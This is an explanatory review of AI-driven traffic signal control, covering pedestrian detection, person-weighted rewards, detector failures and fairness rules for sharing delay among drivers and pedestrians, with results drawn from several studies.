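Sprute and colleagues recorded traffic at signals in the German cities of Lemgo and Bielefeld, trained software on the recordings and tested it in different light and weather. They also worked out how to connect it to existing signal controllers. They report an overall accuracy of 96% for detection and vulnerability classification on data from the two cities, but an overall figure can hide poor results for a small group. If 2% of pedestrians used wheelchairs and the software got every one of them wrong, it could still score 98%.

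The effect on waiting is less clear. Fraunhofer's *Traffic lights controlled using artificial intelligence* lists the project's targets as 30% shorter waits when many people are waiting and about 25% fewer people crossing on red. Fraunhofer IOSB-INA's *Fraunhofer project KI4PED in IRCAI Top 100 Index* (2026) still describes shorter waits as an aim and gives no measured change in waiting or in crossing on red.

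KI4PED applies machine learning mainly to detection and prediction. A sister project in Lemgo, KI4LSA, produced a learned controller that uses cameras and radar to measure how many vehicles are waiting, how long they have waited and how fast traffic is moving. In simulation, the controller improved traffic flow by 10% to 15%. Connecting the two systems would let the controller's designers include a pedestrian count in its reward.

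To give the right amount of extra green, a system has to recognise which group a pedestrian belongs to. *Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction* (2025) describes a system that uses two cameras at each crossing to look for wheelchairs, crutches, rollators and walking sticks. The researchers put the extra crossing time at 7.9 seconds for visually impaired pedestrians and 2.7 seconds for people with a "mobility burden". The system gives the second group up to 3 seconds more green, so if it mistook a visually impaired person for someone in that group, the green could end about 5 seconds too soon.

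Detecting people in this much detail raises privacy concerns. Fraunhofer chose LiDAR over cameras because a point cloud shows a person's outline but not their face, and says the system complies with the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. Where a city uses cameras, roadside equipment can convert the images to counts and delete the images immediately. Apps are harder to make anonymous, because a request for a longer green reveals that the phone's owner may have a disability, as well as where and when they cross. A city can limit the risk by having the phone send only the crossing time its owner needs, without a permanent identifier.

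### How errors enter training and operation

Detector errors can affect both a learned controller's state and its reward. A simulator tracks every pedestrian, so the designer can calculate the reward from true counts while limiting the state to what real detectors would report, such as the recent button presses in the Manchester study. If 11 people are typically waiting when the button has been pressed, the trained values will reflect 11 people, even though the input is a single bit. This works only if simulated pedestrians arrive roughly as real ones do.

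If a policy trains on perfect counts but then relies on a sensor that detects a third of the people in groups, it responds to a crowd of 12 as it learned to respond to four people.

A controller that keeps learning on the street also gets its reward from detector data. If a sensor detects a group of people with probability p and the designer gives each of them weight w, their effective weight is w × p. With equal weights and the LiDAR unit in FHWA's test, a lone adult would count as 1, a wheelchair user as 0.66, each member of a group of three as 0.33 and a child like the test dummy as 0. Dividing the weight by p restores the intended weight on average if p is known and above zero, but no correction can account for people the sensor never detects.

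Surtrac corrects its vehicle counts in a similar way. If the upstream detector has recently counted eight vehicles for every ten at the stop line, the software divides new upstream counts by 0.8. In simulation, this brought average speeds almost back to their level with perfect counts. The correction relies on each vehicle passing two detectors, whereas pedestrians are detected only when they press the button.

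Undercounting a queue does more harm than overcounting it. Xie and colleagues explain that when Surtrac overestimates a queue, it wastes about 4 seconds of green before it detects that the lane is empty, but when it underestimates one, the vehicles left over remain uncounted in later cycles.

Missed detections do more harm when they repeat from frame to frame than when they occur at random. *No Pedestrian Left Behind* (Aly and ElAarag, 2026) presents a camera system that adds 3 seconds to the crossing phase, up to twice, when a child, an older person or a person with a disability is still crossing with less than 4 seconds left. In simulation, it cut the share of pedestrians still in the road at the end of the phase from 9.10% to 2.60%. The simulated camera misses a person in 26% of frames, at random, and the system stops tracking people after about ten frames without a detection, or a third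 of a second at 30 frames a second. If misses are random, the chance of ten in a row is about 1 in 700,000 (0.26¹⁰). Real misses tend to repeat, because someone hidden behind a van in one frame is usually still hidden in the next, so the benefit on a real street would probably be smaller.

### When a detector fails

A count of zero can mean that the crossing is empty or that the detector has failed. In FHWA's thermal test, one sensor tracked people crossing the road but did not count them, because its detection zone reached the edge of its view. FHWA suspects that network faults may explain why the other sensors missed some lone adults in daylight. A controller relying only on the counts would have treated the crossing as empty in both cases.

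Detectors therefore need to report their condition separately from their counts. Surtrac 2.0 alerts city staff when a camera stops working. Engineers can also check whether a reading is plausible. If a crossing averages ten independent calls an hour, an hour without any would happen by chance only about once in 22,000 hours, so a button that registers no calls during a busy hour is probably broken. Engineers should include such failures in a learned controller's training, each marked as missing data. Otherwise they should program the signal to switch to a fixed-time plan when a detector fails.

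When a detector fails, the safe default is to assume that people are there. If a pedestrian button or sensor fails, the controller uses pedestrian recall, with a crossing time long enough for the slower people whom the sensor would normally detect. If a bicycle detector fails, it uses the bicycle minimum green in every cycle, and if a vehicle detector fails, it gives the phase a set green in every cycle. These defaults add delay because the controller can no longer skip a phase that nobody needs.

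Automatic detection is safer when it can only add to what pedestrians would get without it. If a sensor that extends the green misses someone, that person still gets the ordinary crossing time. Pittsburgh has also tested a function that cancels a call when the person seems to have left. If the sensor misses someone who is still at the kerb, they could lose their turn. Engineers can reduce this risk by cancelling a call only when a working sensor has tracked the person walking away. They can also keep the push button, so that a child whom the sensor misses can still request a green.

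## Rewards that count people instead of vehicles

A person-weighted reward counts drivers, bus passengers and people at the kerb, using numbers from detectors or a designer's estimates. In simulation, controllers trained this way usually reduce people's total delay, but they don't always shorten the wait for pedestrians.

### The general form

Most person-weighted rewards are versions of one formula:

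R = −(w₁N₁ + w₂N₂ + …)

N₁ is the number of people in the first group waiting at that moment, w₁ is that group's mode weight, and so on for the other groups. If every weight is 1, the ten drivers, 40 bus passengers and 20 pedestrians from the earlier example give a reward of −70.

The sum of these counts over time equals everyone's total delay, because someone who waits for 30 seconds appears in 30 successive one-second counts. A controller that maximises this reward over a long horizon therefore minimises the total delay across all people, however unevenly that delay is distributed. Thirty people who each wait a minute add as much to the total as one person who waits half an hour.

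Designers differ in whom they count, even when they describe their controllers as "human-centric":

| Design | Pedestrians | People in cars | Bus or tram passengers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MA2B-DDQN (Zhang and colleagues) | each person | each person | each person |
| Charlotte controller and DeCoR (Poudel and colleagues) | each person | each car as one | not counted |
| *HumanLight* | not counted | each person | each person |
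| STDSH-MARL | not counted | each person | each person |

None of the four rows includes cyclists. STDSH-MARL is the Melbourne controller in *Spatio-temporal dual-stage hypergraph MARL for human-centric multimodal corridor traffic signal control*. Its overview diagram shows pedestrians and cyclists, but its reward covers only travellers in cars, buses and trams.

An earlier Melbourne design, described in *Intelligent vehicle pedestrian light (IVPL)* (Yazdani, Sarvi and colleagues, 2023), included pedestrians by aiming to minimise "total user delays" instead of total vehicle delays. Its reward covers time lost at red lights and the delays that vehicles and pedestrians cause each other, for example when someone crosses on red and a driver has to brake. In a simulation of one junction, calibrated with camera and loop data, the controller outperformed a fully actuated signal.

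### Equal weights on a Melbourne corridor

MA2B-DDQN controls three junctions on Elgin Street in Melbourne, and Zhang and colleagues set all its mode weights to 1:

r = −(people in delayed vehicles + delayed pedestrians)

A vehicle counts as delayed when it moves at less than 5 km/h, and a pedestrian when standing at a crossing. Both terms count people at a single moment, which avoids the mix of measures in the Manchester delay reward.

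The controller plans two phases, or half a cycle, at a time. It sets a combined length for the two phases, from 30 to 70 seconds, that applies to all three junctions, and divides that time between the phases separately at each junction. In one example, the 51 seconds are made up of greens of 15 and 26 seconds and two changes of 5 seconds each.

The controller chooses one of 49 splits for each of three junctions and one of 41 durations, which makes about 4.8 million combinations (49³ × 41). An ordinary Q-network would need a separate output for each combination. Zhang and colleagues use action branching, which gives each of the four choices its own set of outputs, so the network estimates only 3 × 49 + 41 = 188 values.

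The researchers tested the controller in seven traffic scenarios, with 20 simulation runs of each. In all seven, it had a lower total delay than two fixed-time plans and seven other learned controllers. The table shows its average delay per vehicle and wait per pedestrian, in seconds, next to those of CMRM, a learned controller that another team published in 2025. The seventh scenario had no pedestrians.

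| Scenario | MA2B-DDQN, vehicles | MA2B-DDQN, pedestrians | CMRM, vehicles | CMRM, pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Off-peak | 98 | 77 | 156 | 46 |
| 2. Rush hour | 134 | 72 | 238 | 57 |
| 3. Morning school traffic | 111 | 78 | 207 | 56 |
| 4. Afternoon school traffic | 79 | 86 | 166 | 56 |
| 5. Near capacity | 192 | 63 | 253 | 44 |
| 6. Rising from moderate to heavy | 197 | 56 | 299 | 48 |

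MA2B-DDQN had the shortest vehicle delay in every scenario, but never the shortest pedestrian wait. Zhang and colleagues describe CMRM's results as unbalanced because its total delay in the first scenario was 45% higher. Pedestrians in that scenario would still have waited 31 seconds less each with CMRM.

The advantage also shrank as traffic neared capacity. MA2B-DDQN's total delay was then only 2.75% below that of its closest rival, MAA2C, and pedestrians waited 63 seconds under MA2B-DDQN, compared with 42 under MAA2C. Zhang and colleagues explain that when every lane is nearly full, the number of lanes limits the flow more than the signal timing does.

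### Why pedestrians can lose when everyone counts equally

Zhang and colleagues attribute the longer pedestrian waits to far more people travelling in vehicles than on foot. In the first scenario, about 104 vehicles and 68 pedestrians were waiting at any moment under MA2B-DDQN. At 1.5 people per vehicle, that would be 156 people waiting in vehicles. A second of green then saves more person-seconds when it goes to vehicles than to pedestrians, unless many people are waiting to cross.

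The square-root formula for the best interval between pedestrian phases shows the size of this effect. With each car counted as one, the best interval for one pedestrian a minute was 155 seconds. With 1.5 people per car, the cost of each phase rises from 201 vehicle-seconds to about 302 person-seconds:

T = √(2 × 302 × 60) = 190 seconds

Counting the people in cars therefore lengthens the interval by 35 seconds. With ten pedestrians a minute, it rises from 49 seconds to 60. If one of the five vehicles waiting at the start of each phase were a bus with 40 people, the delay would be about 1,033 person-seconds and the best interval would be nearly six minutes. A good controller would avoid this by letting the bus through first, but the pedestrians would still have to wait for the bus.

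These figures compare a person-weighted reward with one that already includes pedestrians. Even a 190-second interval is an improvement over a purely vehicle-based reward, which never favours running an exclusive pedestrian phase.

An experiment with MA2B-DDQN shows the same conflict in a trained controller. Zhang and colleagues kept the reward the same but removed action branching, which made the controller worse at its task.

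| Scenario | Total delay with branching | Vehicle delay, without → with | Pedestrian wait, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −16% | 130 → 98 s | 51 → 77 s |
| 2 | −30% | 281 → 134 s | 55 → 72 s |
| 3 | −47% | 234 → 111 s | 60 → 78 s |

The better controller came closer to its designers' goal, and pedestrians waited 17 to 26 seconds longer as a result. Designers therefore can't rely on more training or a better algorithm to help pedestrians when the goal favours the larger group.

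Pedestrian waits also varied widely between controllers with nearly the same total delay. In the first scenario, Zhang and colleagues raised the learning rate, which sets how far each correction moves the estimates, to ten times its usual value. Total delay fell by 2%, and the average pedestrian wait fell from 77 seconds to 49, while vehicle delay rose by only 2 seconds. Raising the discount factor γ from 0.95 to 0.96 cut total delay by 9% but increased the average pedestrian wait to 106 seconds.

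Near capacity, pedestrians waited 267 seconds under MA2B-DQN, a version of the controller with a simpler learning rule, compared with 63 seconds under the controller itself. Total delay was only 9% higher. Chance differences between training runs may explain part of the gap. Even so, a designer who compares controllers only by total delay could unknowingly pick one that serves pedestrians badly. Reporting each group's waits separately would let the designer choose, among controllers with similar totals, the one with shorter pedestrian waits.

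### A street where pedestrians are the majority

A reward that counts people favours pedestrians where most travellers are on foot. The controller in *Joint Pedestrian and Vehicle Traffic Optimization in Urban Environments using Reinforcement Learning* runs signals in a simulation of Craver Road, which crosses a university campus in Charlotte, North Carolina. The simulated road has one junction and seven mid-block crossings. The researchers estimated pedestrian traffic from the campus Wi-Fi logs and vehicle traffic from 21 minutes of video. Pedestrians outnumbered vehicles by about eleven to one.

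The reward multiplies the number waiting by the longest wait among them, and then applies an exponential penalty:

Q = (number waiting × longest wait) ÷ scale

R = −(sum of e^Q)

The sum has four terms, one each for vehicles and pedestrians at the junction and at the mid-block crossings. For pedestrians at a mid-block crossing, the scale is 10. If four people are waiting there and the first to arrive has waited 10 seconds, Q is 4 and the penalty is about 55. If the same four are still there 10 seconds later, Q is 8 and the penalty is about 2,981, while a plain count would still be 4.

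This gives someone waiting alone a better chance of a green light. One person who has waited 40 seconds produces the same penalty as four people whose longest wait is 10 seconds. However, the researchers cap the total penalty at 100,000 to keep training stable. A lone pedestrian reaches that cap after about 115 seconds, and further waiting does not increase the penalty.

At twice the measured demand, the learned controller cut the average pedestrian wait from 6.0 seconds under fixed-time signals to 2.0, and the average vehicle wait from 42.6 seconds to 20.5. It changed the lights more than five times as often as the fixed-time plan. It also learned to give vehicles green at several crossings at once, without being programmed to coordinate them.

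Part of the gain may come from looser rules on crossing time. In the fixed-time plan, each pedestrian phase at the 32-foot mid-block crossings had a 7-second walk interval and 9 seconds of clearance. The learned controller chose a phase every 10 seconds, and the simulator inserted a 4-second yellow before each change to red. The researchers describe no pedestrian clearance time for it. Someone who stepped off at the end of a 10-second green would still have 18 feet to cross when the yellow ended. A fair comparison would hold both controllers to the same walk and clearance times.

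In the Melbourne simulation, pedestrians cross during the vehicle green, which has a minimum of 10 seconds. With the usual US timings, a 42-foot crossing needs 19 seconds, so the signal would also have to enforce a longer minimum whenever people are crossing.

### Choosing the crossings as well as the timings

How long people take to cross a road also depends on how far they walk to a crossing. Poudel and colleagues built DeCoR to choose both the signal timings and the positions of the mid-block crossings on the same campus road. One learned policy generates a layout, and a second learns to control the signals on it. The simulator measures how both performed, and the first policy then generates another layout.

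The reward for the layout is

R = −(average time to reach a crossing in seconds) − 2 × (number of crossings)

An extra crossing is therefore worthwhile only if it brings the average down by more than 2 seconds. The best layout had four mid-block crossings instead of seven. Averaged over several levels of demand, the time to reach one fell from 89.8 seconds to 73.2, a saving of 18%. (The average saving of 23% that Poudel and colleagues report divides the difference by the new time instead of the old one.)

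On the new layout, the learned controller reduced the average pedestrian wait from 5.95 seconds under fixed-time signals to 1.26, and the average vehicle wait from 28.4 seconds to 9.9. Better crossing placement saved pedestrians more time than this, about 17 seconds each on the way to a crossing. A reward that counts only waiting at the signal leaves out this larger saving.

The average does not show who gains and who loses. Three of the seven original crossings each served only 2% to 5% of the demand, so removing them would barely change the average. The few people who used them could still face a much longer walk, which matters most to those who find walking hard.

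Poudel and colleagues also tested the exponential penalty separately by training the controller with and without it on the same layout. With the penalty, total waiting fell by 55% for vehicles and 15% for pedestrians, and the longest waits fell by 32% and 18%. Since only the reward changed, this is better evidence for the penalty than the comparison with fixed-time signals.

DeCoR's results are also limited because the simulated pedestrians obey every signal, the controller detects everyone near the crossings without error, and the researchers did not model injury risk. They report no conflicts between vehicles and pedestrians, but simulated road users follow the simulator's rules for giving way, so this is weak evidence of what impatient people would do.

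### Counting passengers but not pedestrians

*HumanLight* (2024) calculates pressure from the number of people instead of vehicles. For each movement through a junction, it divides the number of people on the incoming lane by the lane's capacity, then subtracts the same ratio for the outgoing lane. The reward is the negative of the sum of these differences over all movements. On an incoming lane, a bus carrying 40 people adds as much pressure as 40 cars carrying only their drivers.

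A crowded bus far from the junction could then trigger a green light before it could use it. HumanLight therefore counts only vehicles that could reach the junction within the next 10 seconds. At a speed limit of 40 km/h, that includes stationary vehicles within about 80 metres and vehicles already travelling at that speed within 111 metres. On a corridor with 800-metre blocks, this restriction alone cut the average delay per person by 53%.

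The designers compared HumanLight with MPLight, a learned controller with the same kind of neural network but a reward based on vehicle pressure. They tried several levels of shared travel. At the lowest level, most people drove alone, as Californian commuters did in 2021. At the highest, about 41% had switched from driving alone to shuttles and buses. The table gives average delays in seconds.

| Setting | Person delay, MPLight → HumanLight | Vehicle delay, MPLight → HumanLight |
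|---|---|---|
| One junction, most drive alone | 59.6 → 59.0 | 58.8 → 61.3 |
| One junction, many share | 28.9 → 16.6 | 29.0 → 29.3 |
| Grid of 16 junctions, most drive alone | 146.3 → 107.0 | 143.8 → 110.4 |
| Grid of 16 junctions, many share | 59.8 → 25.7 | 57.4 → 40.5 |

At the single junction, counting people instead of vehicles made almost no difference when most people drove alone, because the two counts were then nearly equal. When many people shared a vehicle, it cut the average delay per person by 43%, with almost no increase in the average delay per vehicle.

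Vehicles also gained on the grid, which the designers attribute to the restriction to nearby vehicles. Part of HumanLight's advantage therefore comes from better information rather than from counting people. A setting called e separates the two effects. At e = 1, HumanLight counts every occupant, and at e = 0 it counts each vehicle as one but keeps the restriction. At the single junction with many people sharing vehicles, the average delay at e = 0 was about 24 seconds, so of the 12 seconds that HumanLight saved per person, about 5 came from the restriction and 7 from counting people.

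None of this benefits pedestrians. HumanLight can serve its eight phases in any order and skip any of them, so nothing guarantees that a particular crossing gets a turn. HumanLight suggests treating pavements as extra lanes to count pedestrians, or penalising long pedestrian waits, but leaves both to later work. STDSH-MARL has the same gap, although it reports cutting waits for tram passengers fairly consistently.

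### How strong the comparisons are

A fair test of a person-weighted reward would train the same controller twice, once with a reward that counts people and once with a reward that counts vehicles. HumanLight comes close, and its designers cite a similar test by Wang and colleagues from 2022. In that test, at a single junction, a controller that counted passengers and non-motorised travellers cut waiting by 6.3% compared with one that counted vehicles. Comparisons with fixed-time signals tend to show much larger reductions, of 50% or more.

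The fixed-time plans for Melbourne, which ignored pedestrians, were a weak baseline. Zhang and colleagues calculated them with Webster's formula, which engineers have used since the 1950s to find the cycle length that minimizes vehicle delay. The formula divides by the unused share of capacity, so the cycle becomes extremely long as traffic approaches capacity. Average pedestrian waits under the two plans ranged from 205 to 604 seconds.

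Waits of this length imply cycles that few engineers would accept. With an effective walk time of 11 seconds, an average wait of 317 seconds at one crossing would mean a cycle of about 11 minutes. If that wait were spread over three crossings, the cycle would still be nearly four minutes, while NACTO recommends 60 to 90 seconds. The learned controller could not produce such long cycles because its limits kept every cycle between 60 and 140 seconds, and in one test its cycles lasted 70 to 112 seconds. A fixed-time plan with a 90-second cycle might therefore have achieved much of the same improvement for pedestrians.

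In Charlotte, the fixed-time plan gave each direction at the junction 90 seconds of green, although a vehicle arrived only about every 18 seconds. The mid-block signals repeated a 62-second cycle whether or not anyone was waiting. A push button that stopped traffic at the first gap would have been a stronger baseline. The researchers also simulated the mid-block crossings without signals, where drivers had to give way. At the measured demand, the 2025 controller did no better than these unsignalled crossings for pedestrians or vehicles, and it saved vehicles time only when demand rose.

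### Who sets the mode weights

In most of these designs, the researchers chose the mode weights themselves. Equal weights are the easiest to defend because they count a second of each person's time the same. But they also count a wait in the rain beside traffic the same as a wait in a heated car, and they leave out the pollution and danger that each car brings to the street. With equal weights, the reward also depends on who travels today. If long waits have already discouraged people from walking, the controller counts few pedestrians and gives them even less green time.

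Some weights that look like technical settings affect how much each group of road users counts. In DeCoR's reward, Poudel and colleagues divide the vehicle term by 2 and the pedestrian term by 10, because pedestrian queues are usually about ten times as long. Before the exponential is applied, a vehicle queue at the junction therefore counts five times as much as an equally long pedestrian queue with the same longest wait. The exponential widens the gap, so when the pedestrian penalty is 1.6, the vehicle penalty for the same queue length and wait is 12.

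This scaling keeps either term from dominating the training, but it also discounts pedestrians because there are many of them, which is the opposite of counting people equally. The 2025 version divided by 8 and 10, so the two groups counted almost the same at the junction. The change did pedestrians no visible harm on a road with so few vehicles, but it could on a busier one.

*HumanLight* lets the city set e anywhere between 0 and 1 to decide how strongly a full vehicle outweighs a nearly empty one. Its designers recommend basing the value on studies of how much time people would need to save before they gave up driving alone. They also suggest treating every bus as full where passenger counts are missing. An almost empty bus then gets the same weight as a full one. A city might accept this to attract passengers, but the reward no longer counts people equally.

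A weight that works at one junction may fail at the next. The square-root formula shows why. If a city wants a pedestrian phase every T seconds, the pedestrian weight it needs is

m = 2K / (rT²)

where K is the person-seconds that each phase costs people in vehicles and r is the number of pedestrians arriving per second. For a phase every 60 seconds at the example junction, with 1.5 people per car, the weight is about 1 with ten pedestrians a minute but 10 with one a minute. Traffic matters as much as pedestrian numbers. If K fell to a tenth at night, the quiet crossing would need a weight of only 1. A city that gave every junction the same weight would therefore get short waits at some crossings and very long ones at others. If it wants the same maximum wait everywhere, it has to set that limit directly.

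Trained policies transfer no more reliably than reward weights. Poudel and colleagues added a fifth mid-block crossing to their four-crossing layout without retraining. A policy trained on many layouts kept average waits to 1.4 seconds for pedestrians and 13 for vehicles. Another policy, with the same reward formula and weights but trained only on the final layout, left pedestrians waiting 55 seconds and vehicles 163. Poudel and colleagues tested only this one road, and they describe moving a policy to a different network without further training as an open problem.

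## Rules for sharing delay fairly

A controller can achieve a low total delay by making a few people wait a very long time. *Efficiency and Equity are Both Essential* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a junction where the north–south road is saturated and the east–west road is quiet. The policy that gets the most vehicles through never stops the north–south traffic, so drivers on the quiet road never get a green. A person-weighted reward doesn't rule this out, because a controller trained on it still minimises a total. A designer who wants to prevent such waits needs a rule for sharing delay and a way to measure whether the controller follows it.

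### Five rules and their measures

Traffic researchers have taken most of their fairness rules from moral and political philosophy:

- **Utilitarian:** total delay should be as low as possible. For a fixed number of travellers, the average delay ranks plans in the same order.
- **Egalitarian:** delays should be as equal as possible. The usual measure is the Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes. It is the average difference between two travellers' delays, divided by twice the average delay. It is 0 when everyone waits equally long and close to 1 when one person in a large group bears all the delay.
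- **Rawlsian**, after the philosopher John Rawls: the worst-off person should do as well as possible. The measure is the longest wait.
- **Sufficientarian:** nobody should wait longer than a set limit. The measure is the number of people above it.
- **Fairness between groups:** groups such as drivers and pedestrians should have similar average delays. The measure is the gap between the averages.

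These rules can favour different plans even in a small case. Suppose six drivers and four pedestrians use a junction. Under plan A, nine of these people wait 20 seconds each, but one pedestrian at a quiet crossing waits 100 seconds. Under plan B, each driver waits 10 seconds and each pedestrian waits 60 seconds.

| Measure | Plan A | Plan B | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total delay | 280 s | 300 s | A |
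| Gini coefficient | 0.26 | 0.40 | A |
| Longest wait | 100 s | 60 s | B |
| People waiting over 90 s | 1 | 0 | B |
| Gap between drivers' and pedestrians' averages | 20 s | 50 s | A |

The details of a measure matter too. With a limit of 50 seconds instead of 90, plan A leaves one person above the limit and plan B leaves four. Raeis and Leon-Garcia (2021), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Fair Traffic Signal Control*, measure equality with Jain's index, which comes from computer networking:

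J = (sum of waits)² / (number of people × sum of squared waits)

A Jain's index of 1 means all waits are equal. Plan A scores 0.58 and plan B 0.60, so plan B is slightly fairer by this measure, although plan A is clearly fairer by the Gini coefficient.

Researchers also use the labels differently. Riehl and colleagues treat the longest delay as the Rawlsian measure. In the Delft University of Technology master's thesis *Equity in traffic light control*, Hendriks (2021) treats it as the sufficientarian measure, because the thesis doesn't set a limit.

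The longest wait also depends on a single traveller, so it can vary a lot by chance. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Mixed Traffic Control* (2025), which controls robot vehicles instead of signals, reports two steadier measures. One is the wait that only 1% of vehicles exceed. The other is the longest period in which the average wait on any approach stays above 60 seconds.

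### The generalised Gini objective

Weng (2019), in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a training objective based on the generalised Gini index, which economists devised to measure income inequality. Applied to waits, it gives

cost = w₁ × (longest wait) + w₂ × (second-longest wait) + …

where the weights are positive and each is smaller than the one before. If the weights are almost equal, the cost is close to the average wait. If nearly all the weight is on w₁, it is close to the longest wait.

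Siddique, Weng and Zimmer (2020), in *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning*, chose this objective because it has three properties. Efficiency means that a plan scores better if it shortens someone's wait without lengthening anyone else's. Impartiality means that the score doesn't depend on who has which wait. Equity means that moving some delay from a person with a long wait to one with a shorter wait improves the score, provided the amount moved is smaller than the difference between the two waits.

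The designer still has to choose the weights. If each weight is half the one before, plan A scores 60 and plan B scores 57 (lower is better), so plan B is better. If each weight is 60% of the one before, the scores are 52 and 54, and plan A is better. The designer also has to choose whose waits to compare. If the formula is applied to the average waits of drivers and pedestrians, with weights of ⅔ and ⅓, plan A scores 33 and plan B scores 43, so plan A is better.

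Weng warns against putting all the weight on the worst-off person. Under such a rule, it would be better for ten people to wait 99 seconds each than for one to wait 100 seconds and the other nine not to wait at all.

The objective also complicates training, because a designer can't apply it to each step separately and add up the results. Suppose one of two roads has to wait 10 seconds in every cycle, and the weights are again ⅔ and ⅓. The formula gives 6.7 for each cycle, whichever road waits, so two cycles add up to 13.3 whether the same road waits twice or the roads take turns. Applied to each road's total wait, the formula still gives 13.3 if the same road waits twice, but only 10 if they take turns. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also notes that step-by-step rewards cannot express this objective.

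Siddique and colleagues therefore had the controller estimate future waits on each road separately and applied the weights to those estimates. They also point out that a policy with some randomness can be fairer than a fixed one. If a car arrives on each of two roads at once, a controller that always serves the same road first favours that road's drivers.

Both early tests used a simulated junction with eight lanes. In Weng's test, the average wait rose from 421 to 427 time steps, or 1.5%, and waits became much more equal across lanes. Siddique and colleagues adapted three learning algorithms to share delay between four roads. All three produced more equal waits than their ordinary versions, with what the researchers call a limited rise in the average wait.

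The reward adds up the waits of all the vehicles on a road. A road where twenty cars wait 10 seconds each therefore counts as worse off than a road where one car waits 100 seconds, so the objective can still neglect a lone driver. Adding up pedestrians' waits in the same way would cause the same problem at a quiet crossing. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses this objective.

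### Rewards that penalise long waits

A simpler approach is to make each second of waiting count for more as the wait grows. In the reward of Raeis and Leon-Garcia, a vehicle that has waited d seconds adds a penalty of 1 + α(2d − 1) for the current second. Over a wait of w seconds, these penalties add up to

w + αw²

With α at 2, one wait of 30 seconds adds a penalty of 1,830, while two waits of 15 seconds add 930 in total. In simulation, this setting reduced both the longest wait and the wait that 5% of vehicles exceeded, compared with α at 0.

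Squaring the waits can still leave someone waiting a very long time. In the ten-traveller example, the squared waits add up to 13,600 under plan A and 15,000 under plan B, so plan A gets the higher reward whatever the value of α, even though one traveller waits 100 seconds.

Yan and colleagues instead changed a throughput reward so that each vehicle that gets through the junction adds T^η to it rather than 1, where T is the vehicle's travel time and η (eta) is a parameter they call the equity factor. With η at 0, every vehicle adds the same amount. With η at 0.25, the best of the three values they compared, a vehicle that took 160 seconds adds twice as much as one that took 10. With η at 1, it adds 16 times as much.

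If η is too high, the controller can increase its reward by making people wait. Suppose a reward loses 1% of its value with each second of delay. With η at 1, letting through a car that has taken 50 seconds is worth 50 now but 0.99 × 51 = 50.5 a second later, so holding it back gives a higher reward. With η at 0.25, it is worth 2.66 now and 2.65 a second later, so letting it go now is better.

In the heaviest simulated traffic, the controller with the equity factor η got 86% of vehicles through within the hour, compared with 82% for max-pressure control and 78% for a fixed plan with equal green times. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of η, because the controllers also differed in other ways. In tests that changed only η, setting it to 0 worked better than setting it to 1 in light traffic but worse in heavy traffic, when queues on neglected lanes kept growing.

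A reward of this kind has to define when a wait begins. Drivers on a main road often arrive with delay from earlier junctions, and counting it would give them an advantage over drivers from the side streets. *Adaptive Traffic Signal Control based on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which simulates seven junctions on North Avenue in Atlanta, therefore counts only the delay at the current junction. This can leave out most of the delay for a driver who has stopped at all seven.

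Designers may also drop a fairness term when it makes training harder. *A Distributionally Robust Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Intelligent Intersection Control* (2026) describes a reward that penalises waiting time as well as queues, to keep a few vehicles from waiting indefinitely. The researchers removed the waiting-time penalty for a simulated network in Monaco, where road lengths vary so much that waiting times can make training unstable.

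*A Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Approach to Autonomous Traffic Signal Control* (2025) comes closer to a sufficientarian rule. It limits how long a light may stay green and how many times the controller may skip a phase or a green. The penalty for breaking a limit is averaged over all the lights, so neglecting a single movement adds little to it. Fixed logic outside the reward can enforce such limits strictly.

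### Fair to which travellers?

Almost all rules for sharing delay fairly divide it among vehicles, lanes or roads. Riehl and colleagues list nine earlier studies of fair signal control, from 2010 to 2023, with the measure each one used. Most measured how much delay or travel time varied between vehicles. One measured the average delay of public transport, and none of the listed measures covers pedestrians or cyclists separately.

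The controller in Raeis and Leon-Garcia's study may give pedestrians too little time to cross the main road. The researchers let it change phase at most once every 10 seconds, including 3 seconds of yellow, partly to give pedestrians time to cross. But the main road has six lanes, and if each is 12 feet wide, someone walking at 3.5 feet per second needs about 21 seconds to cross it.

A rule for fairness between groups can also favour the larger group. In the same study, another controller is designed to let through 1.5 vehicles on the main road for every one on the side road. The researchers based this ratio on average traffic and wanted to protect the main road from surges on the side road.

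### FairSCOSCA

Riehl and colleagues instead changed existing rule-based control. They made two separate changes to their reconstruction of SCOOT and SCATS, which they call FairSCOSCA.

One change adds waiting time to the calculation that gives extra green to the phase with the most saturated lane. The new formula is

extra green = λ × [α × D − (1 − α) × P]

D is the difference in saturation between the phases, and P is a penalty that grows exponentially with the time vehicles have waited on the opposing roads. α sets the balance between the two, and λ scales the result. In the published version, the penalty can cancel the extra green time but can't make the phase shorter than it was.

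The other change helps vehicles that have just missed a green. If a vehicle arrives at a red light and would wait longer than a set threshold, the controller ends the current green a few seconds early and gives those seconds to the waiting vehicle's phase. The phase that lost time gets it back in the next cycle.

The researchers simulated five junctions on Schorndorfer Strasse in Esslingen, Germany, using traffic from an afternoon peak in March 2024. The table shows averages over 20 runs of each controller.

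| Controller | Gini coefficient | Longest delay | Total travel time | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCOOT/SCATS type | 0.509 | 878 s | 326 h | 127 s |
| With the waiting-time change | 0.499 | 852 s | 314 h | 114 s |
| With the early-switch change | 0.496 | 808 s | 331 h | 129 s |
| Max-pressure | 0.577 | 1,247 s | 329 h | 145 s |
| Fixed-time | 0.641 | 2,677 s | 411 h | 325 s |

The waiting-time change improved all four measures, but only slightly. The longest delay is the least certain result, because its standard deviation was 323 seconds across runs of the unmodified controller. Even the best controller left someone delayed for more than 13 minutes.

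The unmodified SCOOT/SCATS-type controller was much fairer than max-pressure control. Riehl and colleagues explain that the degree of saturation falls when a phase has plenty of green, so the system stops adding more. Max-pressure control has no such limit and can give a quiet road almost no green time.

The results for side roads are less clear. With the waiting-time change, the median delay fell from 138 seconds to 129 for drivers who started on side roads, and from 115 to 98 for those who started on the main road, so the gap between the groups grew from 22 seconds to 31. In a second table in the paper, the gap in average delay shrank from 6 seconds to 2, but delays rose for both groups, which is hard to reconcile with the lower overall average.

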